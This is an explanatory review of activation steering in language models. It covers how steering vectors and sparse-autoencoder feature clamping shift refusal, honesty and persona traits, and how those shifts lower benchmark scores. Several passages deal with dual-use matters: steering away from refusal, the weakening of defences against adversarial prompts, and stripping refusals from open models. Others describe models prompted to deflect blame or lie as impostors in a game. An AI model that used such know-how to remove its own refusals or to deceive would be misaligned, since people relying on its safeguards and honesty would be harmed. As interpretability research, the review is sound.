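# What the capability side effects of steering reveal about entangled representations

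## What is steering, and what would it mean for a behavior to share machinery with a capability?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A researcher picks a behavior, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, and finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with it. Pushing those numbers along or against that direction while the model generates text can make it refuse more or flatter less. Often the model also gets worse at arithmetic, starts to ramble or changes its tone. These side effects might mean that the behavior and the lost ability depend on the same parts of the model, or only that the push was too crude and disrupted other parts as well.

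A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each layer, every token position has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

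Researchers call the running sequence of these activations the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering a model toward several values at once, describes each layer as reading from the stream and writing back to it, with the model picking the next token from what the stream holds at the end. Each layer writes by adding to the stream. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position on its own and adds the result. So if someone adds something to the stream at layer 13, every later layer works on the altered version.

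### How to make a steering vector

The standard recipe needs pairs of contrasting examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, took prompts with two opposed answers, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite, ran the model on both, recorded the activation at the answer, and subtracted. The average of those differences is the steering vector:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the activation on the answer that shows the behavior, h⁻ is the activation on the other answer, and N is the number of pairs. Raj used between 204 pairs (for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction) and 900 (for sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear). The subtraction mostly cancels whatever the two answers have in common and ideally leaves the behavior.

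Any other difference between the two sets of answers also goes into the vector. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used questions that the model answers by letter. They randomized which letter stood for the behavior, because otherwise the vector might have represented the letter A instead.

This recipe is called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). An older method, Activation Addition, uses a single pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other variants that work on individual attention heads or use the main axis of variation among the differences. The difference of means remains the usual choice.

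Steering itself is then one addition at a chosen layer:

h' = h + a·v

The number a is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes away from the behavior. The right layer depends on the model. Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2 but 17 to 19 (of 28) in Qwen2.5 7B. Values of a are not comparable across models because their activations differ in length, so Raj also reports the length of the push divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. A ratio of 0.2 means the push is a fifth as long as a typical activation there.

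Another method, directional ablation, removes a direction instead of adding it. It subtracts each activation's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Holding a feature at a fixed value

The other main form of steering uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to represent the model's activations with a few active parts. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained one on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of 24,576 numbers, called features, only 32 of which are active at a time. Its decoder approximately reconstructs the original activation from that list. Researchers guess what a feature stands for from the text on which it is active, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that such descriptions can fail to predict the effect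 of steering with it.

To steer, they fix one entry at a chosen value c on every token, whatever the text (this is "clamping"), decode the edited list, add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to capture, and hand the result to the next layer. If the decoder is linear, as it usually is, this comes to

h' = h + (c − z)·d

where z is the feature's natural value on that token and d is the direction that the decoder assigns to it. So clamping is also the addition of a vector, only with a strength that changes from token to token. On a token where the feature is already at c, nothing happens. On a token where the feature is inactive, z is zero and the push has its full size c. This means that clamping a refusal feature at a high value pushes hard on text that has nothing to do with refusal, a page of algebra for example.

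### Measuring what else changed

Work on capability loss often uses four benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from law to physics. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that many people believe. MT-Bench poses open-ended tasks over two turns of conversation, and another language model grades the answers. A change in TruthfulQA score is a side effect of steering toward refusal, but it is close to the intended effect of steering toward honesty.

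Researchers usually measure coherence by having a judge model score the output according to written instructions. The prompt printed in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is text that is not valid English, 50 is rambling, and 100 is an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. The judge must ignore correctness, so a completely wrong answer can still score 100. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have their judge give two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for fluency and one for whether the response addresses the instruction.

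A coherence score cannot replace a benchmark, because a steered model may lose much of its knowledge of chemistry and still write fluently. Nor can a multiple-choice benchmark replace a coherence score, because the model only has to give a letter, so the test would miss free-text answers that run on without stopping. When Raj moved from multiple choice to free text, 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, contained at least one that had not stopped after 4,096 tokens.

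### What "entangled" can mean

O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a refusal feature lowered scores on benchmarks unrelated to refusal. They suggested that such features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities than previously understood", but noted that they had only observed the effect and could not explain its mechanism.

If the suggestion is right, it also affects other ways of removing or editing a behavior. Removing a behavior that shares machinery with the model's general abilities damages those abilities, and an edit that spares them has to be much more precise than it would be if the behavior were separate. This applies to developers and to anyone trying to strip the refusals out of an open model. But "entangled" can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

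Saying that a behavior shares machinery with a capability can be a claim about geometry. Suppose an activation has only two entries, (x, y), and the behavior's direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that a capability depends on a later part of the model that reads the activation along (0.6, 0.8), meaning it computes 0.6x + 0.8y. Adding 2 units of the behavior's direction raises x by 2, which unintentionally raises the capability reading by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the later part read along (0, 1) instead, it would compute just y, and steering would not change the reading.

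Steering with strength a along a direction v changes the reading along another direction u by a times the inner product of v and u. If both directions have length 1, the inner product is their cosine similarity. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) calls two directions entangled when their inner product is non-zero, which means that changing one also changes the other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 (0.016) in magnitude, so 0.6 would be a very large overlap.

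If the behavior and capability directions only partly overlap, steering can still change the behavior without changing the capability reading. For example, each unit of steering along (0.8, −0.6) moves 0.8 of a unit along the behavior direction and changes the capability reading by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This is impossible when the two directions coincide. *VIAS* makes the corresponding point that when steering vectors for different values lie along the same axis, reweighting them can't produce a new direction.

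Perpendicular directions can interfere as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that orthogonality does not guarantee independence once one intervenes on the model, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a component outputs y − x when that is positive and 0 otherwise, where x is the behavior and y is the information a capability needs. The directions for x and y are perpendicular. When x = 0 and y = 1, the component outputs 1. Steering that adds 2 to x makes the difference −1, so the component outputs 0 and no longer passes the information downstream, even though y has not changed. The behavior and the capability share this component, but a cosine computed at the layer where steering is applied would not reveal this.

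Sometimes the claim is only that two properties occur together in text. Braun's example is that toxic text usually has negative sentiment. A model steered toward toxicity will write more negative text, even if it represents toxicity and sentiment in separate directions and handles them in separate components, because it learned to write from text in which the two go together. Refusals, similarly, tend to be short and apologetic. If steering toward refusal shortens the answers, that is a real off-target change, but it is only weak evidence about the model's internals. Entanglement properly means shared machinery, either overlapping directions or shared components, and co-occurrence in text can produce a side effect without either.

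### Generic damage, and what counts as evidence

The rival explanation for capability loss is generic damage. The layers after the push learned to work on activations of a certain kind, and a large enough push in any direction produces activations unlike those. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that activations normally lie on a manifold, a thin region of activation space, and that the further steering moves an activation from it, the less reliably the rest of the model can decode it. The paper separates preference, the model's leaning toward the concept, from utility, whether the model produces a coherent answer to the task. In its experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, utility is highest near zero steering strength and falls as the push grows, and a formula derived from the manifold account fits the curves well.

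This explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence against entanglement. The manifold is an assumption, and the analysis treats preference and utility as independent from the start, so it could hardly have found that the two share anything. A loss that grows with steering strength does not favor generic damage either, because entanglement can also produce one. In the two-number example, doubling the push from 2 units to 4 doubles the unwanted change in the capability reading from 1.2 to 2.4.

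Both explanations, then, predict that strong steering will lower benchmark scores. A side effect is evidence of entanglement only so far as it is likelier under entanglement than under generic damage, and what counts is the ratio

P(side effect | entanglement) / P(side effect | generic damage)

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the bottom half. Say that a vector costs the model 10 points on MMLU, and that a loss of that size has a probability of 0.8 if the behavior is entangled with general knowledge. If pushes of the same size along random directions cost 10 points just as often, the ratio is 1 and the loss tells us nothing. If they do so only one time in twenty, the ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, and someone who began at even odds should now put them at 16 to 1. The MMLU score is the same in both cases. (The two explanations can also both be true, and then the question is how much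 of the loss each accounts for.)

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. When steering suppressed SAE features jointly, a check for numeric placeholders in the text flagged 7 of 72 outputs (roughly 10%). When steering used random directions that changed the activations' length and direction by about as much, the same check flagged 6 of 2,400 (0.25%). The size of the change alone is therefore a poor explanation of this particular failure. However, seven outputs is a small sample, and the comparison does not show whether the cause is an overlap, a shared component or an association in text.

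Improvements can be more informative than losses, because generic damage gives no reason for a model to get better at anything. Yang and colleagues found that some weak steering raised scores on measures it was not aimed at, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains. They interpret this as entanglement between concepts, though co-occurrence in text might still explain part of it.

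## What happens to unrelated abilities when refusal is steered?

O'Brien and colleagues, who are usually cited for the claim that refusal is entangled with general ability, were trying to make a model safer. Phi-3 Mini refuses most harmful requests that are stated plainly, but it often complies when someone frames the same request as role play or a hypothetical. They tried to fix this without retraining by holding one refusal feature at a high value. This largely worked, but the model's scores in general knowledge and arithmetic fell sharply.

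They trained their SAE on the residual stream after layer 6 of the model's 32, because the SAE reconstructed that layer much better than the others they tried. To find refusal features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Then they clamped these features to 12, one at a time, on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. Clamping feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising the share of unsafe prompts the model refused from about 58% to 97%.

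The main experiments clamp this feature to 10 or 12. The table also includes XSTest, whose safe prompts sound alarming (such as "How can I kill a Python process?").

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
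| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 55.20% | 68.00% | 67.20% | 83.50% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 36.40% | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |

Going from 10 to 12 raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by about 5 points, but lowered the MMLU score by another 23 points and the GSM8K score by another 34. At 12, the model also refused more than two thirds of Wild Guard's safe prompts.

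With the system prompt, which told it to behave responsibly and refuse harmful requests, the model refused more of XSTest's safe prompts than it did with the feature at 12, yet its MMLU score fell by less than a point and its GSM8K score rose slightly. So refusing readily does not by itself make a model worse at arithmetic. Refusal and arithmetic could still share machinery, because a prompted model can leave its refusal machinery inactive during an algebra question, whereas the clamp turns the feature on at every token.

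O'Brien and colleagues also made 64 attention heads give more weight to the system prompt, which lowered MMLU to 56.30%. When they restricted the choice to heads that hardly affected multiple-choice answers, refusals of unsafe prompts rose only from 69.5% to 70.8%. That could mean refusal and question answering use some of the same heads, or only that these particular heads do very little.

### The same refusals at a different cost

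A second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, again with an SAE on layer 6. Clamping feature 28305 to 2.5 raised the refusal rate on unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.81% to 79.97%. The MMLU score fell from 67.95% to 59.09%, TruthfulQA from 68.71% to 64.59%, and GSM8K from 78.85% to 60.65%.

In this run, Llama lost 18 points on GSM8K, but its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts stayed at 8.00%, according to the detailed results in the appendix. Its refusal rate on safe Wild Guard prompts rose only from 3.07% to 11.85%. The summary table lists the XSTest rate as 60.65%, but that is almost certainly the GSM8K score printed in the wrong column.

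The appendix reports results for another Llama feature, 22992. Clamped to 3, it produced nearly the same refusal rate (81.03%) on unsafe prompts as the first feature and a similar MMLU score (57.61%), but TruthfulQA fell to 23.97% and GSM8K to 6.82%. The two features' GSM8K scores differ by more than 50 points despite their similar refusal rates, so much of the loss must depend on which direction is used for steering.

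### Where the losses fall

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on any of the benchmarks, so refusals in words can't explain the steered model's lower benchmark scores. But a model can decline to answer in other ways. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) used tests of social bias that include "unknown" among the options. On religion questions whose text does determine the answer, steering moved 83.2% of the items to "unknown", and accuracy fell from 0.484 to 0.084. Searching the responses for apologies would not have detected this. MMLU has no "unknown" option, so the model can't have declined in the same way there.

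The SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, but this error has far too little effect to account for the drops. Running Phi-3 Mini on the reconstructions without steering gave 66.46% on MMLU, 66.25% on TruthfulQA and 85.67% on GSM8K, a loss of about 2 points on MMLU and small gains on the other two. The steering runs also added the reconstruction error back in, which should remove even this small loss.

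Every MMLU category lost accuracy, including mathematics, where questions seem unlikely to trigger a refusal. The losses were very uneven. High-school world history fell from 81.43% to 27.00%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while college mathematics fell only from 35.00% to 30.00%. The difference is partly a floor effect, because college mathematics started only 10 points above chance.

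Subjects with similar scores before clamping also ended far apart. Professional medicine fell from 73.53% to 26.10%, and world religions from 74.27% to 52.05%. The three history subjects, professional medicine and professional law all ended within 2 points of chance, and their questions tend to include long passages or case descriptions. World religions and anatomy, which mostly ask short factual questions, kept much more of their accuracy. The clamp may therefore have hurt the reading of long texts more than the recall of facts. O'Brien and colleagues did not test for length, and it is at most part of the explanation, because marketing has short questions and still lost 48 points.

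### Lost knowledge or disturbed answering

MMLU questions are multiple choice, with four lettered options. The steered Phi-3 Mini picked C much more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread about evenly across the four. Steering may have damaged the model's ability to work out the answers, so that it defaulted to one letter. Or it may have left that ability intact and interfered with the step that turns an answer into a letter.

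A bias toward C could be enough to produce the whole drop. Suppose that steering makes the model answer C on a share p of the questions, whatever they ask, and leaves it untouched on the rest. C is correct a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

0.25p + 0.688(1 − p)

A model with all its knowledge intact would score the 35.98% measured at a clamp of 12 if it blindly answered C on about 75% of questions, and the 58.62% measured at a clamp of 10 if it did so on about 23%. Blind C answers could therefore explain both scores without any loss of knowledge, but a model that had really forgotten the answers might also choose C more often.

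The most extreme settings are more informative because the scores fall below chance. With Llama's feature 22992 steered at 8, MMLU accuracy was 1.66%. A model that had lost all its knowledge and guessed would score about 25%. To score under 2%, it must almost always fail to give a usable letter, or reliably pick wrong ones, which would take knowledge.

Another experiment on Phi-3 Mini supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the value that the SAE's encoder gave feature 22373, instead of clamping the feature. Multiplying by 100 hardly changed the benchmark scores. Multiplying by 1,000 reduced MMLU to 0.26%, but TruthfulQA, which they posed as true-or-false statements, was still at 62.56%, close to the unsteered 65.00%. The model had not lost its general ability to judge statements, whatever caused the drop on MMLU.

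Other work also shows that a model's choice of letter doesn't always reflect whether it knows the answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes a model that correctly chose "a) heat of fusion" but switched to "b) latent heat" when steered, even though the question and options were unchanged. *CorrSteer* (2025) selected SAE features to improve Gemma-2 2B's MMLU scores, and these features were related to output format because the unsteered model tended to produce something other than A, B, C or D. Such steering can raise an MMLU score without adding any knowledge.

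A good way to test the drift toward C would be to relabel the options. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* for vectors built from multiple-choice questions about social norms. After they reassigned the letters, steering moved the scores more toward the old letter than toward the judgment it had stood for. Feature 22373 did not come from multiple-choice questions, so it has no letter built into it this way. But one could still label the options X, Y and Z, shuffle them, or ask for the answer in words to see whether accuracy recovers. O'Brien and colleagues report no such test.

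A preference for C cannot explain the drop on GSM8K, where the model works through each problem to reach a number. A modest disturbance at each step could cause most of that drop because errors compound, so its size doesn't show that the model forgot how to do arithmetic. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it solves about 82% of problems, but at 90% per step it solves only about 35%. These step rates are invented, but the results are close to the measured 82.50% and 35.56%.

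The printed examples don't show whether the steered model made a mistake in its reasoning or skipped the reasoning altogether. In one problem, three quarters of a building's 120 apartments are occupied, and the model has to work out how many are empty. The answer is 30, but O'Brien and colleagues print the steered model's reply as 270.0, without any working.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, does not depend on answer format. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), steering with a difference-of-means vector for refusal raised perplexity on general text from 12.84 to 17.63 in Gemma 2 2B, and by about 32% in Llama 3.2 3B and 21% in Qwen 3 8B. So refusal steering can affect more than the choice of an answer letter. But this is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because a model that gives extra probability to words like "sorry" everywhere will also predict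 ordinary text less well.

Steering therefore probably produces scores below chance by disrupting how the model answers rather than by removing what it knows, while the moderate losses could come from either. Disrupted answering would still be compatible with a narrower kind of entanglement. Refusing is a decision about the form of a reply, so it could plausibly share mechanisms with other such decisions, like whether to give a letter or show working, without sharing any with knowledge of history.

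### The philosophy feature

To test whether the side effects were specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues steered feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. When someone asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model brought in Kant's idea of a self beyond the empirical world. It also credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", but it still gave the correct location of the United Nations headquarters.

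This feature has no obvious connection with safety, yet amplifying it could lower benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying refusal did. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the losses were "a function of limitations in feature steering writ large" rather than clearly a trade-off between safety and capability. In the abstract, they instead emphasize entanglement, which is the explanation most people remember.

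The control seriously weakens the idea that refusal is special. If steering a philosophy feature lowers performance as much, then a loss of this size is very little evidence about refusal in particular. Both features could still be entangled with general abilities if they depend on mechanisms that the benchmarks also require. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the widespread effects suggest "a lack of modularity" in the features they tested. If most features in this SAE overlap with general abilities, that is both a limitation of feature steering and a case of entanglement.

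The comparison is fair in one important respect. The SAE's training settings fix the length of its decoder directions, so clamping either feature to the same value adds a vector of the same length wherever that feature was inactive. But the comparison uses only one other feature, which is not very neutral. It turned up in the same Molotov refusal as the refusal features, and clamping it to 12 raised the measured refusal rate on safe prompts from 5.84% to 30%, though the judge model may have counted philosophical digressions as refusals. Its benchmark losses may also have a different cause from those of the refusal features, since a model that digresses into philosophy is no longer following the instructions.

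How much could depend on the choice of feature? *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B with three features, one at a time and at the same strength, and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy started at 37.9% and fell to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Someone who happened to take the third feature as the control would conclude that steering is nearly harmless, and someone who took the first would conclude that it is ruinous. (GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is another score below chance.)

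Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured 300 features in each of four models and also found that some steer much more cleanly than others. Statistics computed before steering partly predicted which ones, and were better predictors than how often or how strongly a feature is normally active. The study steered features only weakly and measured side effects as changes in other features rather than lost benchmark points. Even so, one philosophy feature cannot represent features in general. Later work has started to use broader controls. *REINS* (2026) compares its own method of refusal steering with that of O'Brien and colleagues, and also suppresses randomly chosen SAE features as a negative control.

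Some evidence also suggests that the SAE used for steering causes part of the loss. *AbsTopK* (2025) found the same trade-off in Qwen and Gemma models, where conventional SAE steering improved safety but lowered MMLU scores. An SAE whose features can take negative as well as positive values also improved safety and lowered MMLU scores less. If the whole loss came from how the model represents refusal, changing the SAE should not have helped. However, the new SAE may have found a refusal direction that overlaps less with the model's other representations.

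### Steering away from refusal

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered in the opposite direction, to make models stop refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They found much smaller losses. They tested five ways of finding a steering direction on four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured MMLU, GSM8K and fluency before and after steering.

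Only one of the twenty combinations lost a statistically significant amount on these general measures. It steered Qwen2.5 7B with a vector trained directly to make the desired replies more likely, and accuracy fell from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K. On the same model, a plain difference-of-means vector lowered MMLU by 3 points and GSM8K by 1. The method used to find the vector can therefore greatly affect how much steering harms unrelated abilities, even when the model and the goal are the same.

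Some of these models changed less, but a large change in refusal does not have to come with a loss of ability. Llama 3.2 3B, steered with a difference of means, went from complying with 68% of the harmless requests to practically all of them, and gained a point on both MMLU and GSM8K. Clamping feature 22373 to 10 in Phi-3 Mini also changed refusals by 32 points, but it lowered the model's scores by 10 points on MMLU and about 13 on GSM8K.

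The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. Goyal and Daumé intervened at one layer and one token position because they expected this to be least disruptive, and they picked the steering strength that best separated harmless from harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature on every token, early in the network. Steering away from refusal may also lower benchmark scores less than steering toward it, because a model answering an algebra question has little refusal to remove.

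One of the five methods removes a direction for mistaken refusals, after reducing its overlap with the direction for justified ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised compliance on a hard set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%, while MMLU fell by 1 point and GSM8K rose by 2. If the model needed information along that direction for either benchmark, removing it should have hurt performance, so these abilities do not seem to depend on the direction. Adding a large push along it could still harm them, for instance because a later component reacts to the sum of several inputs.

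The lack of significant losses is also limited evidence that steering leaves unrelated abilities intact. Each test used 500 questions, so a drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from noise, and steering with the difference of means did lower Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 points. Gemma 2 2B scored 0% on GSM8K both before and after steering, mainly because it ignored the required answer format, though its answers were often right. Those scores can't show whether steering hurt its math ability, but when Goyal and Daumé graded more leniently, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well.

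Steering also weakened the models' safeguards against adversarial prompts, so it changed more than the target behavior even though benchmark scores stayed the same. In a 2025 workshop paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues found that even the measure of the target behavior can be misleading. They steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate scores did not show this.

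In a hypothetical example, a model gives 40 stereotyped, 30 anti-stereotyped and 30 unrelated completions out of 100 before steering, and 40, 50 and 10 after. It produces as many stereotypes as before, but their share of the relevant completions falls from 57% to 44%, which looks like success.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning compresses a model's activations into fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviors overlap and steering less precise. If so, entanglement would result partly from training, and the two fine-tuned models that O'Brien and colleagues steered would be especially prone to it. The same steering vector might also be larger relative to a fine-tuned model's activations, which would make it more disruptive even if behaviors didn't overlap.

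## Do honesty and persona steering cost as much as refusal steering?

If a trait and a capability use the same representations, the capability loss from steering should depend on the trait rather than the method. Making a model more honest by a given amount should lower its benchmark scores by roughly the same number of points whichever method is used, and a trait that causes a large loss in one model should usually do so in similar models. If the representations only partly overlap, the loss can vary more between methods because a careful one can avoid the shared part, but every method should still cause some minimum loss.

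Studies of honesty and persona steering mostly don't find capability losses as large as those from refusal steering. In one 70-billion-parameter model, honesty steering lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 16 points, depending on how the researchers applied the same direction. The method that caused the largest drop had almost no effect on the score in another model. The small losses should be interpreted cautiously, though, because in several cases the steering was largely absent while the model took the test.

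### Honesty and compassion

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) described an early method for steering models toward honesty in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones, and the best classifier was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered only the heads with the best classifiers. They shifted each head's output along its truthful direction by a·σ, where a is the steering strength and σ is the standard deviation of the head's normal activations along that direction. Steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA.

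The side effect they describe is a loss of helpfulness. A model that answers "I have no comment" to every question never states a falsehood, so their main measure multiplies truthfulness by a score for informativeness. Evasive answers are a real side effect, but they result from what the benchmark counts as truthful and aren't evidence of shared representations. The method also slightly improved scores on three other benchmarks, which doesn't fit the idea that steering toward honesty always reduces capability.

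Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, because they applied the same direction to Llama-3.3-70B in three ways. In the honesty experiment, a system prompt gave the model a role and a failure it was responsible for, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and told it to deflect when the affected user asked about it. In the compassion experiment, the system prompt made the model dismissive toward people in distress. In both experiments, steering had to undo the prompt's effect.

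For each trait, they fitted a linear classifier to good and bad responses from 50 training scenarios. This gave a unit vector v̂ and a boundary m. A token's position along v̂, written ρ, shows which side of the boundary it is on.

Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) is ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves a token alone unless ρ is below m, in which case it moves the token all the way to a target s:

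h' = h + (s − ρ)·v̂, where s = μ + a·σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ among the good responses. For honesty a was 36, so the target lay 36 standard deviations past the average honest response. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves the same tokens, but in proportion to their distance from the boundary:

h' = h + 2a(m − ρ)·v̂

At a = 1 this reflects a token to the other side of the boundary. For honesty a was 4.

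The table shows the trait scores that a judge model gave, from 0 to 100, and the change in MMLU from an unsteered 82.2%.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty score | MMLU change, honesty | Compassion score | MMLU change, compassion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| SwFC | 75 | about −13 | 78 | about −7 |
| StTP | 77 | −16.4 | 75 | −3.9 |
| StMP | 62 | −3.3 | 71 | −0.1 |

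StTP raised honesty and compassion by about the same amount, but steering for honesty reduced capability four times as much. Herbster and colleagues traced the difference to the honesty boundary. In Llama, tokens from ordinary text such as MMLU questions fall below or around it, so StTP steers them as if they were dishonest. They report no such problem for compassion.

An example with invented numbers shows why this hurts StTP so much more than StMP. If the boundary is at 0, the average honest response is at 2 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the target is 2 + 36 × 0.25 = 11. StTP then pushes a clearly dishonest token at −2 by 13 units and a neutral token at −0.1 by nearly as much, 11.1 units. StMP pushes the dishonest token by 16 units but the neutral one by only 0.8.

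Honesty steering with StTP changed MMLU by only about 0.6 points on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. This supports the explanation, although StTP also raised honesty less there, from 31 to 66. A direct test would lower the boundary in Llama until ordinary text falls above it, then check whether Llama regains the 16 points.

So one identified cause of this capability loss, other than shared machinery, is that the method steered text that needed no steering. That explains why MMLU questions were steered, but not why steering them does harm. The selective methods can't tell us much about the harm, because if StMP barely steers a chemistry question, the model will answer it as before, whether or not honesty and chemistry share any machinery.

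Only SwFC applies the full steering vector to every MMLU token. In Llama, it lowered the MMLU score by about 13 points under honesty and 7 under compassion, but the honesty setting was also twice as strong (4 against 2). Per unit of strength, the losses are about 3.3 and 3.5 points. The comparison is rough because each trait has its own unit (the gap between its good and bad responses), the two vectors were applied at different layers, and losses don't grow linearly with strength. Still, it doesn't suggest that steering for honesty inherently lowers MMLU scores more. On Qwen, the MMLU loss that Herbster and colleagues single out for SwFC came under compassion, the trait with the smaller total loss in Llama.

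Most of this would not show up in a coherence score. At the settings in the table, the judge scored coherence between 87 and 95, compared with 94 or 95 for the unsteered model with a benign prompt. A third experiment steered the model away from toxicity. SwFC at a strength of 3 restored civil answers with a coherence of 90.5, but when it was applied three layers later at the same strength, the model won only 6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. This benchmark compares the steered model's answers to open-ended requests with the unsteered model's, so 50% means no loss. The win rate stayed between 44% and 51% with StTP at every strength tested, and between 49% and 53% with StMP.

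Capability loss can also make steering look more successful than it is. Herbster and colleagues had models play Among Us, a game in which impostors must lie to win, and steered the impostors toward honesty. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with StTP and to 20% with StMP. They attribute the drop to honesty, arguing that these two methods cause no measurable capability loss. But StTP lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the impostors may have lost some of the extra games because they played worse.

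### Persona traits while the model runs

Most work on personas uses a method from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues. The model answers 20 questions under five pairs of opposed system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for a trait such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers.

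Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward six personas, including evil, humorous and "loser" (chronically helpless). MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track this incoherence, and scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only modestly and too late to signal it.

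This is the opposite of the honesty result in Llama-3.3-70B, where coherence held up and MMLU fell. The two patterns are hard to explain if both traits draw on a single shared resource. But there may be a simpler reason that MMLU scores held steady here. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, and if they did the same on MMLU, the model read each question without steering, which then affected little more than the answer letter. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, clamped their refusal feature on every token, including those in the question.

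A method's effect depends on which tokens it steers. When Herbster and colleagues restricted SwFC to the response tokens, the honesty score was 38, compared with 75 when they also steered the prompt. Steering whole MMLU questions in a persona study might cause losses larger than 0.5%.

Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Adding a vector changes the activations by the same amount as subtracting it at the same strength, so the size of the change alone can't explain the difference. They suggest that amplification moves the model toward text it would rarely produce, which would make this generic damage that depends on direction as well as size. Part of the drop for hallucination may also come from the scoring, since they describe coherence as including the absence of hallucinations.

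In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) independently checked the effects of suppression. They subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models, and at the strongest setting both traits had almost disappeared. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they suppressed hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell to 40%. Suppressing the same trait in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B had little effect on coherence. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between the models is large.

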